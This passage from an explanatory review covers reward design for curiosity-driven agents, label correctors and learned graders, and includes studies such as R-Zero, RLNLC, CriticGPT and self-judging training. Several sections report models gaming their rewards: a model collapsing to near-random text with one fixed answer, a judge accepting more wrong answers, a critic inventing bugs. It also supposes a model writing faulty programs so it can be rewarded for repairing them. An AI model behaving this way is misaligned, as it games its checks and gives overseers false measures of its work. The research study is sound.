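Burda and colleagues point out that error can also persist without randomness if the learning algorithm is poor, the model class is too weak, or information is missing. Suppose the right label is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The rule is deterministic, but the best a linear model can do is predict 0.5 for everything, so its squared error stays at 0.25. Cropping a scan has a similar effect. If the tumour lies outside the frame, the labeller cannot learn to detect it, even if the doctors who examined the full scan were consistent.

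When annotators disagree, there may be no error to fix. If the labeller is too weak to apply the rule, however, its labels are wrong, and a stronger model could correct them. A reward equal to the raw error doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though they differ in value to a corrector.

### Removing noise from the reward

One approach is to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which are hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent. They train a network to predict which action the agent took from the frames before and after it. Encoding the leaves doesn't help with this task, so errors in predicting the network's encoding don't reflect their movement. The method fails when the agent's own action causes the noise, as with the channel button. A corrector that chooses which items to send to annotators has the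 same problem, because its choice determines how noisy the answer will be.

In random network distillation, the agent's reward is the error of a network that learns to reproduce a second network's output instead of predicting the future. The second network's weights are random and never change, so the target for any given input is fixed and has no noise. But a trap that keeps producing new images also keeps producing new inputs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The action trapped agents using random network distillation and agents using Pathak and colleagues' encoding.

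Schmidhuber suggested another remedy, also in 1991, which was to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning the fall in the model's error, instead of for the error itself. In the photograph example, the agent would be rewarded for signs while the labeller is improving on them, and would get no reward on average for facial expressions. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure such progress. The simplest measure compares the model's error on an example before and after one training step on that example. But that step moves the model's prediction towards the example's answer, so the error usually falls even when the answer was random.

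Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. Their model makes two predictions for each input, the expected outcome and the variance σ² around it. In its basic form, the training loss is

½ · (squared error)/σ² + ½ · log σ².

Predicting a high variance, σ², reduces the model's loss from a wrong guess but adds a logarithmic penalty, so it lowers the total loss only where errors are large. The agent's reward is the squared error minus a multiple of σ². One test of this reward used pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With plain squared error, the random pairs kept producing much more reward than the predictable ones. With the variance subtracted, both kinds eventually produced the same reward. In small grid mazes, a noise source that crippled the ordinary curious agent barely affected the agent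 trained with the variance subtracted. However, the subtraction may remove more or less than the noise, and variance estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones an explorer is meant to find.

Instead of estimating noise, developers can train several models on the same data and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. On a noisy item, all the models eventually settle on the same average, so the reward disappears. Training several models takes much more compute than training one. Disagreement measures only the variance part of the error. If every model makes the same mistake, such as classifying huskies as wolves, their predictions agree and the agent gets no reward for finding it.

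### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang derive their reward from the total progress on everything the agent has seen. If an example has error e₁ when the agent visits it, then e₂ after the next training step, and so on, its total improvement is

(e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) + … = e₁ − e_final.

The middle terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the right reward is the current error minus the error at the end of training. Nobody knows that final error in advance, so a second network learns to estimate it from the model's error just after each training step. (This network is the "critic" of the title, not a critic that writes feedback.) Schmidhuber's two rewards approximate this formula. His raw-error reward assumes a final error of zero, and his progress reward uses the error after a single step in place of the final error.

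The experiment tested the rewards on a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a fresh random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the border and takes 35,000 steps, while a model learns to predict what each cell shows. The results are averages over five runs.

| Agent's reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of last 5,000 steps spent there |
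|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error above the estimated final error | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true final error | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent with the raw-error reward moved into the random half and stayed there, so the model predicted the learnable half no better than an untrained one. Rewarding one-step progress worked much better, but still not as well as moving at random. Random movement does unusually well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half.

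Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit bonus's poor result to time wasted in the random half, but the random agent spent more of its last steps there than the visit-bonus agent did and ended with less than half the error. They acknowledge that they tested only one grid world, so performance in larger environments is unknown.

Subtracting the final error is a remedy for noise, but it can also make an agent ignore mistakes that the labeller cannot learn to avoid. Bhaskara and Wang note that their estimate of the final error includes any error that this particular model cannot reduce, whether or not the cause is noise. This is sensible for training a model, because it directs the agent to where learning is possible, but it can be harmful for finding wrong labels. If a labeller is too weak to tell huskies from wolves, its errors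 on huskies become part of the expected final error, and a corrector gets no reward for reporting them. The variance estimate of Mavor-Parker and colleagues has the same weakness, because their loss is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error that remains, including any bias.

### Agents that invent the tasks

Some agents write new tasks for a model instead of choosing among existing ones, and earn a reward when the model fails or is unsure. These agents can earn reward by making the tasks noisy.

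Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this with an agent that builds mazes for another agent to solve. If the builder's reward is the solver's failure, it has an incentive to wall off the goal, because no maze is harder than an impossible one. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver and gives the builder the difference between the two solvers' scores:

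regret = second solver's score − first solver's score.

Both solvers score zero on an impossible maze, so the builder gets no reward for making one. The builder does best with mazes that the second solver can finish and the first cannot. As the first solver improves, the builder has to find harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained solvers on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, solvers trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for solvers whose builder was rewarded for failure and 0% for solvers trained on random layouts. On another called Maze, the PAIRED solvers succeeded in 18% of trials and both other groups in 0%.

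The same logic applies to an agent that writes labelling tasks. The table below compares three rewards using made-up success rates. Failure is the share of the labeller's answers that the answer key marks wrong. Regret compares the labeller with a second model. Uncertainty is 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the share of the labeller's repeated answers that match its most common one, so it peaks when half the answers match.

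| Task | Labeller marked right | Second model marked right | Failure | Regret | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Hard but learnable | 60% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Ambiguous, with two equally good readings | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Clear, but the answer key is wrong | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |

Only a reward for regret ranks the useful task first. A reward for failure is highest on mislabelled tasks, because a competent labeller almost always "fails" them, and a reward for uncertainty is highest on ambiguous ones. Training makes this worse, because the labeller gradually masters the hard tasks, which then stop yielding reward, while the ambiguous and mislabelled ones yield as much as before.

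However, the usefulness of regret depends on how well it is estimated. PAIRED subtracts the first solver's average score from the second solver's best, which works well in mazes but rewards luck when the solvers have to guess. With four attempts at the ambiguous task, the second model gets at least one right 94% of the time, so the estimated regret is 0.44, higher than the 0.40 for the hard task. A second model that shares the answer key's mistakes would also let the agent earn reward from mislabelled tasks again.

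*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows that even exact regret can stay high on tasks where the solver is already doing as well as its limited view allows. The builder may then keep setting those tasks and leave out others on which the solver could still improve. The same problem arises with the cropped scan, where a second model that sees the whole image will always beat a labeller that doesn't.

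### R-Zero

The most ambitious version, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), has no answer key. It starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes maths questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, and the Challenger receives the uncertainty reward from the table, minus a penalty for repeating itself. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, and the cycle repeats.

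This works at first. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but it fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The labels had been getting worse from the start. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of them were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. When Google's Gemini marked them, the figures were 71%, 56% and 49%, followed by 42% in the fourth round. The Challenger's reward doesn't depend on whether the label is right, so it does nothing to stop the decline.

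Huang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to harder questions. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions had also stopped making sense, with missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictions. The researchers re-ran R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The agreement filter was supposed to remove bad questions, but only 27.6% of those that passed it in the fifth round were valid. The filter keeps questions that split the Solver's answers, which would explain this if invalid questions tend to do so. Over ten rounds, the average maths score rose from 46.2 to a peak of 49.1, then dropped to 34.6.

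They also tested whether the invalid questions did any harm by training the same model on two versions of a 1,273-question set. Both versions shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were left broken in one version and repaired in the other. The model scored 49.9 after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the broken one, hardly better than with no training.

Bad labels probably explain only part of the decline. Huang and colleagues' smallest model started getting worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while their 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Repetition is another likely cause. Li and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of the fifth round's training data. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so the Challenger could avoid much of it by rephrasing the same problem.

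Systems that learn from images show mixed results. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, which also rewards its question-writer for the solver's uncertainty. But the solver in *MM-Zero* (2026), which also trains without outside data, was still improving after five rounds. Decline within a few rounds is therefore not inevitable, though R-Zero looked healthy for three rounds.

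Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first teaches the Solver to answer "invalid" when a question is flawed. If more than half of the Solver's answers to a question are "invalid", the question-writer gets a negative reward. Otherwise the writer earns a reward for uncertainty, but only if the question isn't a variant of others in the batch. The maths score stayed above R-Zero's best in all ten rounds and finished at 51.9. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5% of the questions were valid.

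In the tenth round, the trained Solver caught 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, but the reported averages imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. That loss is tolerable for a question-writer with an unlimited supply of new questions, but a corrector working through a fixed dataset would lose the same share of its usable items. R-Quest also depends on outside knowledge, because the Solver first learned to recognise bad questions from verdicts supplied by GPT-5.6-Sol. The same model later measured how many questions were valid, so that measurement would miss any flaw that GPT-5.6-Sol cannot detect. The maths scores are better evidence because those tests have their own answer keys.

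## What happens when a learned model judges the corrections?

People who want to correct labels often have few trusted labels or none, so they rely on another model's judgments, as R-Quest does. If that model computes the reward, the corrector can gain reward from the model's mistakes as well as from real corrections. The damage depends largely on whether the corrector can influence the model that judges it, and on which changes it can make to the labels.

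### An agent that cleans labels

The method in Heidari and colleagues' *Learning to Clean* is called RLNLC, short for Reinforcement Learning for Noisy Label Correction. Ordinary supervised training on a set of images with noisy labels first produces a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. Images with similar features count as neighbours. The agent then works as follows:

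- *State:* the whole dataset with its current labels. Each label is a set of class probabilities, so it can be split between classes. A few labels change at random at the start of each training episode, to make the agent explore.
- *Action:* a yes-or-no decision for every image on whether to change its label.
- *Transition:* an image whose label changes receives the average label of its ten nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more. All other labels stay as they are.

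The agent makes each decision at random, with a probability that depends on the neighbours. Let the support for a class be its share of the neighbours' average label. If an image currently has label y, then

P(change) = (total support for classes with more support than y) / (total support for classes with at least as much support as y).

Training adjusts only the agent's feature network, so the agent affects the new labels indirectly, by changing which images count as neighbours.

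The grader has its own feature network, trained on the same noisy labels and then frozen. It computes two terms. The consistency term, C, is minus the average KL divergence between each image's new label and the average label of its neighbours. The alignment term, A, is the same quantity for the changed images only, with neighbours drawn only from the unchanged ones. The reward is

R = exp(C + 0.5·A).

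KL divergence is never negative, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 when every label matches its neighbours' average. Once trained, the agent goes over the dataset 25 times, and a classifier then finishes its training on the resulting labels.

### One label for everything

Neither term of the reward contains a true label. Two consequences follow from the formulas, although the paper does not derive them.

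The first is that giving every image the same label earns the maximum reward. If every image has the label "dog", the average over any set of neighbours is also "dog", so every KL divergence is zero. C and A are then both zero, and the reward is exp(0) = 1. With 100 equally common classes, 99% of the labels would be wrong. The true labels would usually earn less, because images near the border between two classes have some neighbours from the other class.

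RLNLC's action rule makes this solution harder to reach. If no class has more support among an image's neighbours than its current label, the fraction's numerator is zero and the label does not change. A class can therefore spread only to images whose neighbours already favour it over the current label. To relabel everything as "dog", the agent would have to learn features that repeatedly place other animals among dogs. The reward itself does not prevent relabelling everything, so a corrector that could assign any label could collect the maximum reward this way.

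Heidari and colleagues report accuracy gains and no collapse. Test accuracy rose as they increased the number of correction rounds per episode from 1 to 10, but fell when they used 25. They suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the noise, or that too much correction made the labels drift.

### When the neighbours share a mistake

The second consequence concerns blind spots. Suppose there are two classes, husky and wolf, and a correctly labelled husky has ten equally weighted neighbours. Seven are huskies with the wrong label "wolf", and three have the label "husky". The probability that the agent overwrites the correct label is

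0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7.

The new label has a 70% chance of being "wolf". If it is, the agent will never change it back while the neighbours stay the same, because "wolf" now has the most support. If the correct label is kept, it has the same chance of being replaced in the next round, so its chance of lasting three rounds is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the grader uses the same neighbours, changing the label to "wolf" also cuts the image's own penalty in the consistency term from ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 to zero. The relabelled husky then adds support for "wolf" among its own neighbours, so the mistake can spread. The rule never corrects a mislabelled husky whose neighbours are mostly mislabelled too.

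The same rule corrects labels when most of the neighbours are right. A wrong label has a 70% chance of being corrected in each round if seven of its ten neighbours are labelled correctly. If 30% of the labels in a two-class dataset were wrong at random, only about 1% of images would have seven or more mislabelled neighbours. A labeller with a blind spot leaves many more images in that position, because its errors fall on similar images.

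The experiments partly test this weakness. In the main ones, the chance of a wrong label depended on the image's features, so errors were not spread evenly. The table gives the final classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes, and the other two datasets contain real labelling errors.

| Dataset | Share of training labels wrong | Ordinary training (%) | Best rival method (%) | RLNLC (%) |
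|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 75.8 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 39.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 30.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 14.4 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Animal-10N | about 8% | 79.4 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Food-101N | about 20% | 81.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 |

The labels also improved. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels initially wrong, 90% were right after ten rounds of correction. These are good results for a reward that never uses a trusted label, and they show that agreement with neighbours is usually a useful guide. But they are averages over whole datasets, so a blind spot covering 1% of the images could get worse without visibly changing the averages.

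### When the agent and the grader share features

RLNLC's grader makes mistakes, but the agent can't alter it. Heidari and colleagues tested removing that separation by computing the reward from the agent's own feature network. They also removed other parts of the method one at a time. The results below are for CIFAR-100.

| Version | Accuracy with 30% of labels wrong | Accuracy with 50% of labels wrong |
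|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| No alignment term | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| No consistency term | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| No random changes at the start | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Agent and grader share features | 76.9 | 73.8 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, sharing features did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 3.2 points. Sharing features plausibly allows reward hacking, because an agent that controls the grader's features can earn reward by moving images with the same label closer together, whether or not the label is right. The labels then look more consistent even though none has improved.

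The experiment doesn't show that this happened. Heidari and colleagues don't report the reward for this version, and they explain the drop by saying separate networks make training more stable. With half the labels wrong, the drop was only 0.9 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Even so, freezing the grader has little downside and removes one way for the agent to raise its reward.

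### Other sources of reward

An earlier agent got its reward from a classifier that it also helped to train. *Reinforcement Learning for Relation Classification from Noisy Data* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used sentences labelled from a database of facts. If the database listed Barack Obama as born in the United States, every sentence mentioning both received the label "born in", including sentences about his presidency. The agent chose which sentences to keep for each pair of names. Its reward was the average log-probability that the classifier assigned to the database's label on the sentences the agent kept, and the classifier then trained on those sentences.

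This reward favours sentences on which the classifier already agrees with the database. Because the reward is an average, adding a correct but difficult sentence lowers it. For any one pair of names, the agent gets the highest reward by keeping only the easiest sentence for the classifier, or by keeping none if that sentence scores below the average for the whole dataset.

Feng and colleagues checked 300 of the agent's decisions by hand. It had kept 64 sentences, of which 45 had correct labels, and rejected 236, of which 177 had wrong ones. They report this as 74% accuracy, although rejecting everything would have scored 65%. The agent improved the data, since 70% of the sentences it kept had correct labels, compared with 35% of the whole sample. But it also rejected 59 of the 104 correctly labelled sentences, as expected from a reward that penalises difficult examples. A classifier trained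 with the agent got 64% of hand-labelled sentences right, compared with 60% for one trained on all the data.

In *Learning to Learn from Noisy Web Videos*, Yeung, Shen and colleagues (2017) used trusted labels instead. Their agent chose YouTube search results as examples of an activity, and a classifier trained on its choices. The reward was the change in the classifier's accuracy on separate videos that people had labelled. Choosing videos that resembled earlier choices earned a reward only if it improved that accuracy. The agent learned from 300 activities with trusted labels, then chose videos for 105 new activities that had none.

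Yeung and colleagues compared their trained agent with a simple procedure that kept adding the videos its own classifier scored highest. For bobsleigh, the simple procedure picked up a few video-game clips, trained on them, and then chose more and more of them. The trained agent largely avoided this drift. With 100 chosen videos per activity, its classifiers reached an average precision of 77.0, compared with 74.8 for the simple procedure. The agent could still have overfitted to the labelled videos that determined its reward, but the classifier's mistakes did not affect those labels.

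More recent work again uses rewards without trusted labels. *Learning to Label* (2026) describes an agent that helps train a model to outline the object named in a phrase, such as "dog left". For each unlabelled image, the agent sets the confidence thresholds at which a pixel counts as part of the object or the background. Its reward rises when the chosen pixels separate clearly into two groups, when two models agree about them, and when they cover more of the image. A separate penalty discourages unstable thresholds.

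With 5% of the images labelled by hand, the full system scored 67.30 for overlap with the true outlines on the validation set, compared with 66.99 without the agent. Removing any one of the three gains from the agent's reward lowered the score to between 65.36 and 66.35, which is worse than using no agent. The differences are small and come without error ranges, but they suggest that rewarding an agent with a poor proxy for label quality can cancel out the agent's benefit.

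### A critic trained against a reward model

A reward model is the obvious learned grader for written feedback. OpenAI used one to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and the reward model learned from these rankings.

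CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. An invented bug can lead a reviewer to "repair" correct code, which adds to the break rate.

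Finding bugs and inventing them went together. The more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to mention a real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating up to 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised.

Raising the weight w produced longer critiques that missed fewer problems but invented more. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for producing training data. With reinforcement learning alone, the critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but sometimes missed more problems, so this grader did not simply reward long lists of complaints. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and included fewer invented ones.

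The inserted bugs mattered because they gave the raters a known error to judge critiques against. Without one, the raters agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons performed much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the disagreement produced a worse reward model. They did not report training long enough to see whether the reward model's score would keep rising while the critiques got worse. CriticGPT therefore shows errors that a learned grader fails to penalize, but not a full case of reward hacking.

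### A model that marks its own answers

A language model can also be labeller, corrector and grader at once. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each maths question 32 times. As in R-Zero, the most common answer became the label, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. Unlike in R-Zero, the questions came from existing collections, so the results can't be due to an agent writing bad questions.

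At first the method worked about as well as training with an answer key. On two of the three question sets, it matched the best results of answer-key training on separate competition problems. On the third, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the answer-key result. At its peak, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three sets.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it is the same "one label for everything" solution that RLNLC's action rule blocks. Here the model can write any answer, so it can make all 32 attempts agree by always giving the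 same one.

Three changes delayed or prevented the collapse. The first was to stop training at the peak, which can be identified with a small set of trusted labels. The second was to compute the majority answers once, with the original model, and keep them fixed. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. RLNLC similarly benefits from a frozen grader. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard questions, the model learns to agree with itself more easily than it learns to solve the problem.

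Training on just 30 problems did not produce the collapse. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so every attempt earned the same reward and there was nothing more to learn. In a large dataset, the model keeps meeting new questions on which its attempts give different answers, so training keeps pushing it toward an answer that works for every question.

### Why majority voting helps for a time

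*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. This helps when that answer is right, but results in reward hacking when it is wrong.

An invented example shows how average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 80 of 100 questions, where 60% of its attempts are right. On the other 20, its most common answer is wrong and 30% of its attempts are right. Its average accuracy is

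0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

If training makes the model always give its most common answer, overall accuracy rises to 80%, even though accuracy on 20 questions falls from 30% to zero. In this account the improvement also has a limit, because voting on each question separately cannot change a wrong majority into a right one.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this leaves out how questions affect one another. A training step combines the adjustments from many questions and applies them to the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Correct labels push the weights in a shared direction, while wrong majority labels push them in largely unrelated directions that tend to cancel when there are enough questions.

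They tested this on five models by computing the adjustments that majority votes and an answer key would produce from the same attempts. Averaged over many questions, the two adjustments pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined adjustment was still expected to raise the chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

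Actual training, with no answer key in the reward, supported the argument. On 134 hard maths problems that the model did not train on, 66 majority answers were wrong at the start, and 13 of them (20%) were right after 20 steps. About 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. On a wider set of 500 problems, the accuracy of single attempts rose by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training with the answer key.

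Training with the answer key still worked better. On those 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with the answer key. The majority-vote reward also became a less accurate measure of progress. It overstated accuracy on the training questions by 9 points at the start and 15 at the end, while this overstatement hardly changed in the run that used the answer key.

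These findings are compatible with the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, whereas the decline on DAPO came after 400 to 600, and they did not analyse the sharp rise in the randomness of the model's outputs after step 15. Over the nine steps they checked, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They also expect the errors to stop cancelling when many questions share the same mistake, such as a common misconception, and a blind spot produces shared mistakes of this kind.

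The two papers differ on frozen labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from the original model worked about as well as updated ones, while Wilson and colleagues found that they produced much less of the useful adjustment. Frozen labels may slow learning but make runaway agreement harder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes another safeguard called TTRL-Guard, which detects when right answers are vanishing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

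### Making wrong answers more convincing

A judge model reads a single answer and decides whether it is right, often without a reference answer, whereas majority voting compares answers with one another. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this kind of judging with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and judged them itself. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, using preference optimisation, a close relative of reinforcement learning. Zhou measured the true accuracy with a hidden answer key that was not used in training.

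On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge was accepting more of the model's wrong answers. The judge's reward caused this inflation. When Zhou used the same training method and data but rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points.

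A different judge would not have caught most of these errors. The table shows how several models marked the answers before and after training. The last column is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so zero would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference between right and wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65 → 91 | 31 → 6 |
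| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 57 | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 → 92 | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 → 77 | 38 → 17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44 → 55 | 31 → 9 |

Training against all three judges together raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The larger Qwen model, which was not used in the reward, also accepted many more wrong answers. Using several judges gives little protection if they all accept the same kind of plausible mistake.

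A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When Zhou allowed reasoning on a related set of problems, accuracy started at 84% and the judge overstated it by about 9 points after training. With a labeller that is right 80% of the time, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 20 points, as long as the corrector does not break more labels than it fixes. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the judge overstated accuracy in only three of five runs.

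The judge, Qwen3-4B, often had the ability to spot the errors, since it could solve 93% of the test problems when it wrote out its reasoning. But when Zhou asked it to recompute the solution while checking an answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before comparing the two cut this to about 1%, even though it could still see the other answer. Zhou also trained with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only exact matches. In three runs, this judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers checked.

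This remedy works only if the judge can do the task. In a separate test on programming problems, Zhou picked the answer each judge rated highest from 16 candidates. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

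## Why can a grader that is almost always right still mislead training?

A grader's accuracy is an average over a set of outputs, usually collected before training, and reinforcement learning changes which outputs the grader has to judge. In Zhou's experiment, the Llama judge accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training, although the judge itself had not changed. The harm depends more on whether the corrector can learn to trigger the grader's mistakes repeatedly than on how many mistakes the grader makes.

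### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting for a measure can break the link between the measure and the goal. The first two are the mild and severe mechanisms from *Embedded Agency*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure, so it affects every inexact measure. Suppose a grader's score for a correction is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A correction that scores 4 points above average is then only about 2 points better than average, because high scores are partly due to lucky noise. High-scoring corrections are still better than the rest, but by less than the difference in scores.

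In extremal Goodhart, the measure works in the usual range and fails outside it. A grader may have learned a simple rule that suits the labeller's common mistakes but not the unusual labels that a trained corrector proposes. Conditions may also change abruptly at some point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A grader that reads only the first page of a critique has a similar limit, so a critic can put any number of false claims on the second page. A grader's blind spots are usually cases of extremal Goodhart. If huskies are rare in the data used to test the grader, its mistake about them hardly affects its measured accuracy until a corrector starts relabelling huskies.

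Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a critic can then get a higher reward by padding its critiques. An agent can also change the measure directly, for example by editing the answer key.

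Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. One form is the "cobra effect", in which the incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A self-correcting model does much the same thing when it writes faulty programs to earn a reward for repairing them.

### What would make a proxy safe?

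*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy B earns more proxy reward than another policy A but less true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, training can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Few graders pass this test. For example, a corrector might label one item many times. If half its labels are correct and the other half are errors that the grader rejects, its proxy reward and accuracy are both 0.5. If instead 40% are correct, 20% are errors that the grader accepts, and 40% are errors that it rejects, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 but accuracy falls to 0.4. A similar pair of policies exists whenever the corrector could make even one kind of error that the grader accepts, however rarely it makes that error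 now.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show why leaving things out of a reward is risky. The owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, this proxy reward is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, meaning that a higher proxy reward never comes with a worse result for the owner. If only the attic earns a point, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten earns less proxy reward than cleaning only the attic every day, but gives the owner nearly twice as much cleaning.

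Language models sample their outputs, so the stricter case applies to them. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post about the paper, sketches why a proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies the same way as the true reward. The argument covers policies that can remember what they have done. If the two rewards never conflict, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. An agent can flip a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, and both rewards rise steadily with λ. Any other policy earns the same proxy reward as one of these mixtures and the same true reward as one of them, but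 the two mixtures may differ. If a policy matches the proxy reward at λ = 0.6 and the true reward at λ = 0.4, the mixture at 0.5 has less proxy reward than this policy but more true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two values of λ match for every policy, in which case the two rewards give the same ranking. The post adds that the result also holds for the set of all policies close to a starting policy. A KL penalty may make reward hacking smaller or less likely, but it can't make a hackable proxy unhackable.

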